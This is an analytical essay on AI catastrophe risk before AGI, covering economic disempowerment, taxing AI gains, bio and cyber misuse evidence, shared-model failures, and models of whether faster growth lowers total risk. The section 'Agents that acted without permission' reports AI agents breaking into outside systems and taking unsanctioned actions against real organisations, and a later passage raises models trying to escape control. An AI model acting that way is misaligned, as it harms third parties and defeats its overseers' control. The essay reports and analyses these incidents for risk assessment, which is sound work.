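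Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive catastrophes, which come from an abrupt, large-scale event, from accumulative ones. In the accumulative kind, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger, which may be modest, causes an unrecoverable collapse. In Kasirzadeh's thought experiment, set in 2040, AI has polluted public debate with convincing fakes, criminals have attacked power grids through household devices, surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs.

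An AI-enabled coup would be closer to Kasirzadeh's decisive type of risk. Gradual disempowerment builds up slowly, like the accumulative type, but it doesn't need a trigger or a collapse, and the economy might keep growing throughout.

Kasirzadeh's path does not require AGI, so it could add to the risk of catastrophe before AGI exists. How much it adds depends largely on what counts as "unrecoverable", since societies have rebuilt after devastating plagues and wars.

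Even if a loss of power can be reversed, it still affects total risk because it helps determine who is in charge when AGI arrives. If a handful of people control both the leading AI company and the government, they can accept a risk on everyone's behalf that voters would have refused.

### Taxing and sharing the gains

Voters could tax AI and share the proceeds while they still have power. In the invented tax example, if labour's share of national income fell to 10%, a government could keep its revenue at 32% of national income by raising the tax on capital from 20% to about 31%. A transformation well before AGI would give voters time to see the problem and act.

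Growth alone may not pay for public services. In the main scenario of Bastani and colleagues, machines take over an additional 5% of tasks in the market sector and 2.5% in public services, which raises the European Union's output by 12%. Yet if public services grow to meet demand, the budget deficit increases by nearly 1% of output. This happens because income moves from workers to owners of capital, who pay lower tax rates, while spending on public services does not fall as a share of the economy.

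If governments instead freeze the quantity of public services, the deficit shrinks by 1.5% of output. They can expand services by 7.3% without worsening the budget, but people would want an 11.3% expansion. When foreigners own the additional machines, the deficit rises even with services frozen, because much of the income leaves the country untaxed. The model assumes everyone stays employed, so it omits the cost of supporting people who lose their jobs.

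A modest tax rise could close a deficit of 1% of output. The result also suggests that partial automation won't soon let European governments stop depending on their taxpayers, because a government short of money still needs the taxes its workers pay.

Collecting the tax could be harder than setting the rate. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites work by Faivre and Cen on how companies avoid corporate income tax by moving profits and intellectual property abroad. Faivre and Cen favor taxing the activity itself or unusually high profits. *Position* proposes a token tax, a charge on the units of text that AI models process, and urges governments to adopt it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

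A token tax could bring about part of what its supporters fear, because the more a government relies on payments from AI companies, the less it depends on its citizens. Carvalho doubts that the rich and powerful would support a basic income once AGI meant they no longer needed workers, and considers competition policy critical for keeping AI companies from becoming too powerful. But breaking up those companies could make the race to AGI more dangerous, since in the race models risk usually rises with the number of competitors.

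Spreading ownership would give people an income that doesn't depend on a wage or an annual vote in parliament. Ownership is now very concentrated. Growiec and colleagues cite American figures for the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

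Growiec and colleagues conclude that once AI can do all essential work, only policies that affect the owners of capital such as computers and robots will do much to reduce inequality. In their model, software improves so quickly that hardware becomes the scarce input and earns nearly all the income. They favour either universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of these assets, or a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital and rises with capital income. Neither would help much in a country where foreigners owned most of the machines, unless the country could tax them. Growiec and colleagues point out that it makes no difference to the local population whether the gains go to foreigners or to AI systems that control their own wealth.

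Suppose a public fund owns 30% of a country's capital and pays its income equally to all citizens. If capital earns 40% of national income, the fund pays out 12% of national income. If AI raises capital's share to 90%, the payout rises to 27% without any new law. Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, which shows that a democracy can save on this scale.

If citizens owned the shares directly, the government could tax their dividends and would again depend partly on citizens for revenue. But it could also confiscate the shares, so this protection would last only while courts could block confiscation and soldiers would obey the courts.

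## Misuse and dependence on AI systems

AI could also do great harm without changing who holds power in a country. It could give many more people the skills to break into computer networks or make biological weapons. Banks, hospitals and governments could come to depend on it so heavily that they can't work when a model fails. Both dangers could become serious before AGI exists.

### Prices and openly released models

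A commercial boom makes powerful AI easier to get. AI companies compete on price, and some release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can remove the safeguards from these models, and the developer can't monitor what they do with them or withdraw copies already downloaded.

The most capable models are usually closed, meaning that people can use them only through the developer, but open models are not far behind. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports that on short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was 6 to 10 months.

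Open models also cost less to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. A low price can make up for lower ability. An attacker with $1,000 could make 11 attempts at $85 each. If each had a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 69%. At $1.19 each, the attacker could make 840 attempts, and even a 1% chance per attempt would make at least one success almost certain. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not, and a model that lacks a necessary skill will fail every time.

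### Evidence from biology

A small group could probably kill the most people by releasing a pathogen, because it can spread without further help. The best evidence on whether AI makes such an attack easier is a randomised trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

In the summer of 2025, researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without guidance on five laboratory tasks modelled on the steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

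Hong and colleagues had decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference.

But the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

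After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. Both groups still rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows what to do with your hands.

AI helps much more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The study had only 57 participants, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 6.9. Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, experts scored 22%, novices with AI 28%, and the latest models alone 55% to 61%, according to the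 Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, think that novices' lack of hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't supply, explains only part of the difference between the two studies. They reread the conversations and laboratory notebooks from Hong and colleagues' trial. For one task, the original analysis implied that 56 people with AI had prepared correctly, of whom only 12 succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and that the models had made several serious mistakes. The success rate in the hands-on part could therefore be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

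Models from 2026 no longer make some of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger benefit. The null result from 2025 may therefore be weak evidence about current models. It is also weak evidence about people who already have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university-level biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

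No published trial has settled whether newer models give novices material help with dangerous procedures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned a dangerous procedure using either Beam or Kimi K3, without doing any laboratory work. The difference between the models was not statistically significant, and the report concludes that neither gives novices material help. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a comparison between two models can't show how much either adds to an internet search.

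In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models might help people with little scientific training make biological weapons, Hindustan Times reports. The companies took this precaution without waiting for better evidence, and it does not show that their models had provided such help.

### Evidence from cyberattacks

The evidence is much stronger for hacking, where AI can do the whole job on a computer. In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attacks on both simulated networks in AISI's tests. It completed a 32-step attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

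AISI then spent five months building a network with stronger security and no deliberate weaknesses. In December, it announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into this network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had always failed. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the full results.

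Those models had their safeguards turned off, and nobody was defending the network. A configuration mistake in the network also gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Haigh and AISI can both be right, since a skilled security team would make an attack harder, and better tools or a human partner would make the attacker stronger.

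In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk under its safety framework. The company restricted access to the model's full hacking abilities.

Less capable tools are already causing damage. In July 2026, a developer released ARTEX, a free program that uses AI models to look for weaknesses in computer networks. He withdrew it in October after reports that criminals were using it, but copies remained available, and researchers found more than 1,600 publicly accessible installations in November, as Shivam reports in *ARTEX explained*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*, Microsoft found that the program introduces no new attack techniques. Its main effect is to let criminals with few resources carry out complex attacks.

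Several governments reported AI-assisted attacks that autumn. The European Commission took some applications offline, and an attack on Britain's welfare and pensions department interrupted some services. A breach of Canada's export permit system affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada's military export system, government says*.

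### What separates an attack from a catastrophe

Canada restored its permit system within three days, and the European Commission soon restored most of its applications. None of these attacks came close to a catastrophe, because people can usually repair computers, restore data and go back to paper. A cyberattack would not be enough to cause a catastrophe by itself, but it might contribute to one, for example by misleading a nuclear power about a rival's intentions.

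An engineered pandemic could kill far more people, but it takes more work to carry out. Suppose an attempt has a 10% chance of getting the planning right and, if so, a 1% chance of getting through the physical work, for an overall chance of success of 0.1%. AI that made the planning perfect would raise this tenfold, to 1%, but the other 99% of attempts would still fail at the physical steps. These steps are bottleneck tasks, like nursing in the hospital example. Even professional scientists find AI less helpful in the laboratory, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

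The risk of catastrophe also depends on how many people are able to attempt one. Suppose 10,000 people are able to, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, and each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding. The risk is then 0.01% a year, or about 0.2% over twenty years. If AI enables another 990,000 people to try, but their attempts are only a tenth as likely to succeed, the risk rises to about 0.11% a year, or 2.2% over twenty years, and most of it comes from these less capable people.

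These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The trial by Hong and colleagues provides evidence on part of one of them, how much AI helps a novice in the laboratory. It did not cover getting the materials or setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one continuous procedure. An attacker would also need a pathogen that could spread widely enough, despite vaccines, quarantine and isolation, to cause a permanent loss.

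### When everyone uses the same model

AI could also do harm when nobody misuses it. If many companies rely on the same model, one fault can stop them all at once.

Suppose ten companies process a country's card payments, and each one's AI model fails on one day in 1,000. If they use ten different models that fail independently, there will be about 3.7 company failures a year, but customers can nearly always pay through another company. If they all use the same model, the average number of company failures stays the same, but all ten companies fail together, about once every 2.7 years.

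| Arrangement | Average company failures a year | At least five fail on the same day | All ten fail on the same day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate models | 3.7 | Practically never | Practically never |
| Two models, five companies each | 3.7 | Every 1.4 years | Every 2,700 years |
| One model | 3.7 | Every 2.7 years | Every 2.7 years |
| One model, backups that work 90% of the time | 0.4 | Every 1,700 years | Practically never |
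| One model, backups that work 50% of the time | 1.8 | Every 4.4 years | Every 2,800 years |

Adding a second model makes a complete shutdown much rarer but the loss of half the system more common, because either model can fail. Good backups help with both. The last two rows assume that one company's backup can work even if another's doesn't, which would be false if they all used the same backup.

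Backups also depend on people. If staff stop doing a job because AI does it well, they may forget how. In the example, reducing the reliability of the backups from 90% to 50% makes a large shutdown hundreds of times more frequent. A very reliable model could make this worse, because staff would rarely take over and so get little practice. Companies may also decide that regular drills cost too much if they expect a failure only once every few years.

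Systems from different suppliers can still fail together, since they may use the same cloud provider or software. In October 2026, Canada shut down some government websites to fix two weaknesses in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide. The risk of shared failure is older than AI, but AI adds another component that many organisations have in common, and Anthropic and OpenAI already earn most of the revenue of leading AI start-ups.

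A shared model can cause harm even when it works normally. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that if several employers switch to the same hiring algorithm, their decisions can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any one employer's old method. Employers who decide separately make different mistakes, so one may hire a good applicant whom another has rejected. If they share an algorithm, they may all reject that applicant for the same reason.

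*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures how much failure is shared by dividing the observed rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. If two banks each wrongly refuse 10% of good borrowers and their mistakes are independent, 1% of good borrowers would be refused by both. If the actual figure is 5%, the ratio is 5. In the paper's experiments, building systems on the same general-purpose model did not always increase this ratio, perhaps because companies adapt the model in different ways. Counting the companies that use a model may therefore overstate how often they fail together.

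An attack is worse than an accidental fault because the attacker can choose when it happens. If a country used one model for payments, hospitals and electricity, an enemy could disable the model just before a war. A few days without it would probably not be a catastrophe, but a long failure of food, water and power supplies could kill many people and leave the country less able to survive a pandemic or another disaster.

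Dependence could also raise the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives. If a government discovers that a new model may be trying to escape human control, it will want to shut the model down quickly. That is much harder if hospitals and power companies can't work without the model.

### Agents that acted without permission

AI agents accessed external computer systems without permission several times in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. AISI reported that agents in one of its evaluations had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In October, the research firm Transluce warned Canada that an AI system appeared to have tried to break into its national library and archives.

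These incidents weaken the idea that an organisation can protect itself simply by using a different AI supplier. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and could have done so whether or not it relied on them. If thousands of companies run copies of a faulty agent, the copies could all behave badly in similar circumstances, and might harm people who never chose to use AI.

The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI show that a developer can lose control of a capable agent's actions without AGI and without anyone intending harm to outsiders. These incidents, at least, happened during testing, where developers often ask models to attack computer systems, so they don't show how often an agent that answers customers' emails would do the same.

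### AI as a risk factor

AI could make a catastrophe more likely without directly causing one. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or reduces our ability to respond to one. War between great powers is a standard example, because it could lead governments to use nuclear weapons or develop biological ones, even though the war itself might not threaten humanity's survival.

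Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways in which existing or near-term AI could play this role:

- Competition over AI could worsen relations between nuclear powers and make a first strike more likely.
- AI could help someone design a pathogen, while AI-driven social media spreads false claims that discourage vaccination or quarantine.
- False information and political division could prevent action on climate change, and training large models also uses a lot of energy.
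- An AI arms race could encourage developers to neglect safety, and the neglect could continue until someone builds AGI.

Volcanoes and asteroids are an exception. AI doesn't make them more dangerous, except by making governments less able to respond.

The argument is a convincing explanation of how the harm could happen, but it doesn't establish how large the effects are. If a civilisation-ending nuclear war had a 0.05% chance each year, and AI increased that chance by a fifth, to 0.06%, the risk of catastrophe over twenty years would rise by about 0.2 percentage points. A large proportional increase in a very small risk may still be small in absolute terms, but several such increases could add up.

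Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also deliberately leave out most of AI's benefits, so we can't conclude from their paper whether AI makes these dangers worse overall. For example, the same model that helps someone write false claims about a vaccine might help a scientist develop it. Still, their argument shows that counting only the catastrophes AI causes directly would underestimate the risk before AGI.

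### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses in their own networks before attackers do. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes tests of the latest models in the government's cyber defence. Open models take 4 to 7 months to catch up with the best closed models, which gives defenders that long to fix the weaknesses the closed models can find, as long as defenders get access to those models first.

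That is plenty of time for a bank with a large security team, but not for a small hospital whose equipment no longer receives updates. Xataka's *Qué es Artex, la IA principal sospechosa del ciberataque* reports that many ARTEX attacks succeeded because of weak passwords or because the victim required only a password to log in. This is encouraging because the solutions are cheap and well known, but it also suggests that many organisations will not use better defences even when they have them.

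Haigh also advises organisations to prepare for attacks that get through, so that they can isolate a damaged system, keep essential services running and restore data from tested backups. These precautions would limit the harm from an accidental AI failure too.

In biology, defenders have to make and distribute vaccines or protective equipment, which takes longer than fixing software. A model that designed a vaccine in a day would help less if factories still needed months to make enough doses. Physical work slows attackers too, but they might need to succeed only once.

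### Capability or economic transformation?

If a laboratory openly released an excellent hacking model when hardly any companies used AI, nearly all of the danger from misuse would exist without an economic transformation. Few people could do much deliberate harm with a modest model that companies used for payments, deliveries and medical records, but a fault in it could stop much of the economy.

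Misuse depends mainly on what models can do and who has access to them. An economic transformation makes misuse worse indirectly, by paying for better models and lowering their price. It may also give attackers access to more equipment, such as automated laboratories that do physical work for customers.

Dependence on AI comes mainly from economic transformation, because a model's failure can't shut down a hospital that doesn't use it. Capability still matters, since companies won't give important work to a model that does it badly. The danger is probably limited today, since most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, as Carollo and colleagues found. The danger could grow quickly if companies remove the staff and older systems that could take over if AI fails.

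Misuse can become a danger on the day a model is released, but dependence builds up over years as companies reorganise their work. If AGI arrives soon, misuse will probably add more than dependence to the risk of catastrophe before AGI.

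## Whether faster growth lowers or raises total risk

If an economic transformation brings AGI sooner, there is less time for misuse, war or a coup to cause a catastrophe first, but also less time to make AGI safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that, if the world is already at some risk, faster technological progress is usually safer overall, contrary to what many people assume. They set out a model of this in December 2024 and revised it a year later.

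### Less time in danger

Nuclear weapons pose a state risk because they could cause a catastrophe in any year they exist, even if nobody invents anything new. Trammell and Aschenbrenner first assume that all risk is of this kind, so the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is.

Suppose the world has to pass through a stage with a hazard of 0.4% a year. If the stage lasts 50 years, it adds 50 × 0.004 = 0.20 to cumulative risk, and the chance of survival is e<sup>−0.20</sup>, or 82%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and adds 0.10, and the chance of survival is 90%.

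The result still holds if the next stage is more dangerous. Suppose a second stage has a hazard of 0.8% a year and also takes 50 years at the slow pace or 25 at the fast one, after which the world is safe. Cumulative risk over both stages is 0.60 at the slow pace and 0.30 at the fast one, so faster growth raises the chance of survival from 55% to 74%. But people living through the change might well think that growth had made them less safe. After 50 years, the fast world has been through both stages, with a cumulative risk of 0.30, while the slow world has been through only the first, with a cumulative risk of 0.20. A comparison at year 50 therefore favours slow growth, even though fast growth has the lower cumulative risk by year 100.

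In general, cumulative risk under this assumption is

∫ (hazard at technology level A ÷ speed of progress at A) dA

The integral adds up the risk at every level of technology the world passes through. Passing through a level faster makes its contribution smaller, so any acceleration reduces the total if it is finite. If the total is infinite, a catastrophe is certain eventually, and a temporary acceleration doesn't change that. A permanent acceleration can make an infinite total finite if the hazard was already falling, but too slowly to keep the total finite.

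Permanent stagnation is the worst case because the hazard stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924 conditions. The hazard might be lower than it is now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and dangerous biology of the past century again.

However, if growth stopped, a catastrophe might not become likely for thousands of years. Aschenbrenner presented an earlier model in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), a forum post signed "leopold". In the comments, Trammell suggested for illustration that the current hazard might be 1% per century, with 80% of it coming from things that already exist, such as nuclear arsenals and an unstable climate. If growth stopped and the hazard stayed at 0.8% per century, the chance of survival would take about 8,700 years to fall to half. Another commenter started from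 Toby Ord's estimate of a 19% risk from human causes over the next hundred years, and guessed that stopping growth might reduce this to between 0.3% and 4%, mainly by preventing dangerous AI. These estimates are compatible because most of Ord's risk comes from technology that does not exist yet. Stopping growth could therefore make the next century much safer, while the risk from things that already exist could still cause a catastrophe eventually.

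### Why a richer world might be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that the dangerous period could eventually end because richer societies are willing to give up more for safety.

In their model, a planner chooses x, the share of possible consumption that people keep. The rest goes on safety, either as spending or as income lost by banning dangerous products. If technology would allow consumption of A, actual consumption is A·x, and

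hazard = δ̄·A<sup>α</sup>·x<sup>β</sup>

Here δ̄ sets the overall level of danger, α measures how much technology adds to it, and β measures how much people can reduce it by giving up consumption. Under the model's assumptions, α is above zero, so technology is dangerous if nobody takes more care, and β is above both 1 and α.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 2, and technology doubles. If people consume everything they can produce, the hazard doubles too. If they keep consumption where it was, x falls to a half and the hazard becomes 2 × (½)<sup>2</sup>, half its old level. With x at about 0.7, they can consume roughly 40% more at the same hazard as before. So as technology improves, people can choose to become both richer and safer.

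People have more reason to choose safety as they get richer, because another car or holiday matters less to them while their lives matter at least as much. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) uses US policymakers' figures, which imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption. How much this value rises with wealth depends on γ, the term in the interest-rate formula that measures how quickly extra money matters less as people get richer. Doubling consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 13 times consumption if γ is 2, but only to 6.7 times if γ is 1.

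In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner at first gives up nothing for safety, and the hazard rises with technology. Once people are rich enough, precautions become worthwhile and the hazard starts to fall. This rise and fall is an "existential risk Kuznets curve". The name comes from a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution, in which it gets worse as a country industrialises and better once the country is rich.

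Long-term survival is possible only if the hazard also falls fast enough, which in this model requires γ above 1. The value of the future then levels off while extra consumption matters less and less, so the planner tolerates an ever smaller hazard. If γ is below 1, extra consumption stays valuable enough that the planner always accepts some risk, and a catastrophe eventually happens. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies that support a value above 1.

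Their simulation begins in about 1949, with growth of 2% a year and γ at 1.5. The hazard today is about 0.1% a year. That often-cited figure comes from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics and is not an estimate of the danger from AI. The hazard rises for about another 25 years and then falls. The probability of survival from today onward is about 65%.

A leap that gained ten years of progress would raise the probability of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points. It would remove ten years of risk at today's hazard rate, but about nine tenths of the cumulative risk comes after the hazard rate peaks, because the rate then falls slowly, taking around 170 years to halve in the long run. A permanent increase in growth would have a much larger effect. If technology grew by 10% a year instead of 2%, and policy at each level of technology stayed the same, cumulative risk would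 fall to a fifth of its previous level and the probability of survival would rise to about 92%. Policy would probably also become stricter, because a planner who expects a richer future has more to lose.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) starts from the same idea but concludes that safety deserves more weight than faster growth, other things being equal. It predicts that a society will "pivot to safety" as it grows richer, accepting slower growth for better odds of survival. This conflicts less with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's view than it seems to, because they do not oppose regulation. In their model, growth helps largely because it leads society to adopt strict rules on dangerous technology sooner.

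### Safety that improves only with time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which faster growth is disastrous. In it, the hazard is A·x, where x now falls as policies and tools improve safety on a fixed schedule, regardless of progress in other technology. At time t, x is (1 + t)<sup>−2</sup>.

If technology grows slowly, as (1 + t)<sup>0.5</sup>, the hazard is (1 + t)<sup>−1.5</sup>. The total hazard over all future time is 2, which gives about a 14% chance of survival. If technology grows faster, as (1 + t)<sup>1.5</sup>, the hazard is (1 + t)<sup>−0.5</sup>. This also falls toward zero, but so slowly that the total grows without limit, and a catastrophe is eventually certain. The total reaches 2 by t = 3, which equals the slow case's total over all time.

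In most real cases, safety depends partly on the passage of time and partly on technology. We can model this by multiplying x by A<sup>−s</sup>. If s is 0, technology has no effect on safety, and if s is 1, doubling technology also makes precautions twice as effective.

| Response of safety to technology (s) | Cumulative risk, slow growth | Cumulative risk, fast growth | Survival, slow and fast |
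|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | No limit | 14% and 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 4 | 26% and 2% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 37% and 37% |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 45% and 56% |

In this example, faster growth lowers total risk only if s is above 1, meaning that technology improves safety by a larger proportion than it increases the danger.

An AI-led transformation would greatly speed up some safety work, such as testing other AI systems, and an AI company could pay for more such work as its revenue grew. But people would still have to negotiate treaties, and vaccine factories and old hospital equipment would remain bottlenecks.

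A commenter on leopold's post raised two arguments that suggest safety research may respond weakly to faster growth. Wei Dai argues that safe AGI is harder to build than unsafe AGI and that people are putting less effort into it, so slower growth would leave it more time to catch up. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that work on unsafe AGI is easier to divide among many people and gains more from extra computing power. Another commenter replied that resources matter more than time, because a poor and reckless world could have an extra decade and use none of it for safety.

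Time alone achieves nothing, as the reply says, but a boom led by AI companies would not necessarily increase safety spending as quickly as it increased the power of their models. The acceleration would also be uneven, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reassuring result applies only if everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. AI confined to desk work would help people design a pathogen or a cyberattack before it helped them manufacture protective equipment. A transformation before AGI therefore seems closer to the second row of the table than to the fourth. It could move down the table later if robots and automated factories sped up the physical side of safety just as much.

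If safety improves partly with the passage of time, a short delay to AGI can be worthwhile even though it prolongs exposure to state risk. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, waiting ten years adds about one percentage point to cumulative risk. If AGI would otherwise carry a 10% risk of catastrophe, the delay lowers total risk only if the extra time reduces that 10% to below about 9.1%.

### Risk from the step itself

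Switching on the first AGI or running a virology experiment that nobody has tried before could be a transition risk, because the danger would come from the step itself.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball destroys civilisation. Drawing faster gets you to a black ball sooner but doesn't change the chance that one is among the balls drawn. One commenter on leopold's post compared the problem to deciding whether to walk or run through rain. Running keeps you drier if the rain is falling, but if the drops hang motionless in the air, you hit the same number at any speed.

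Faster progress may lower or raise the total transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let transition hazard depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the total transition risk of a given set of steps by 2<sup>ζ−1</sup>. If ζ is 1, speed makes no difference. If ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed reduces the risk by about 29%, and if ζ is 2, the risk doubles. A value above 1 is plausible for AI, because developers who build several new systems at once cannot learn from what went wrong with one to make the next one safer.

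Faster growth can lower state risk while raising transition risk. Suppose that at today's pace the world faces 0.20 of state risk and 0.05 of transition risk before it reaches safety, and that ζ is 2.

| Speed of progress | State risk | Transition risk | Total | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half today's | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.425 | 65% |
| Today's | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 78% |
| Twice today's | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 82% |
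| Four times today's | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 78% |
| Ten times today's | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 59% |

With these invented numbers, doubling the speed is safest. Quadrupling it is no safer than keeping today's pace, and multiplying it by ten is much more dangerous.

The December 2025 version of the paper makes this balance central. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. According to a passage reproduced in *Strategy* (2026), a commentary by the business newsletter 2PM, the safest growth rate can be finite if transition hazard rises more than in proportion to the speed of progress, but it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM concludes that "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." That goes too far, because a positive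 safest rate could still be lower than the current one, and would almost certainly be lower than an unlimited one.

Policy can make fast progress safer. If the planner is already paying for precautions, a brief acceleration lowers transition risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, the limit rises from 1 to 5. This is partly because some precautions cover many experiments at the same cost. A programme that tests wastewater for new diseases can detect an accident at any of ten laboratories, whereas each laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their formula overstates this advantage.

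The higher limit also applies only once precautions have begun. In the paper's simulation, the planner sacrifices nothing for safety until about 25 years from now, so the limit today would still be 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say small changes to the model would make the planner start earlier, but someone who thinks governments currently do very little about these dangers should probably not rely on the higher limit.

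Much of the risk before AGI is state risk, which builds up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts. For example, once criminals can download a model that helps them make a weapon, the danger lasts until defences improve. At AGI, much of the risk is transition risk, which depends on whether developers get one step right. Faster growth could therefore lower the risk before AGI by shortening the period of danger, while leaving the risk at AGI unchanged or raising it.

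### Nobody plans for the whole world

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected that Aschenbrenner's earlier model assumes away "approximately all of the problem" by having a single planner weigh consumption against danger for everyone. A commenter quoted this objection under leopold's post in 2020. Such a planner would spend nothing on nuclear weapons for use in war, would have prepared for a coronavirus after SARS, and would have stopped COVID-19 at the start. In that planner's world, competition would never push AI companies or governments to risk everyone else's lives.

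In practice, whoever pays for a precaution gets only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a country can spend $10 billion to prevent $100 billion of expected harm, 4% of which would fall on its own people. The spending would leave the world $90 billion better off but the country $6 billion worse off. An individual politician or voter has even less to gain. Shulman adds that a government afraid of being conquered will pay for dangerous technology no matter how rich its people are.

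How much this objection weakens the case for growth depends on how governments fail. Suppose a government bears the full cost of precautions but counts only a quarter of the loss from a catastrophe. With the parameters of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, once it had begun to take precautions, it would tolerate a hazard roughly three times as high (4<sup>0.8</sup>) as it would if it counted the whole loss. Survival would be much less likely, but precautions would still increase with wealth, so faster growth would reduce total risk if all risk were state risk.

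If fear of rivals stops governments from taking more precautions as they get richer, the hazard rises without limit as technology advances. A catastrophe is then certain, and faster growth only makes it happen sooner. If precautions improve only as fast as slow negotiations allow, the result resembles the example in which safety improves with calendar time, and faster growth can make a catastrophe certain when survival would have been likely.

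Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that their result can weaken or reverse if policy is far from optimal, but argue that slowing technology reduces cumulative risk only if the policy failure is severe and lasting enough to outweigh the benefits of growth. Their argument also works for any rate at which the planner discounts the future, so the planner doesn't need to care much about distant generations.

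Trammell and Aschenbrenner see some evidence that wealth leads to safety. Ord estimated that in 2020 the world was spending about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk. Three hundred years ago it spent nothing, because the idea that humanity could destroy itself hardly existed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true figure is much higher than Ord's, since his leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that also prevents smaller disasters. But the dangers have grown over the same three centuries, so the rise in spending does not show that wealth caused it. Even if the true figure were 100 times Ord's, it would be only about 0.01% of world output.

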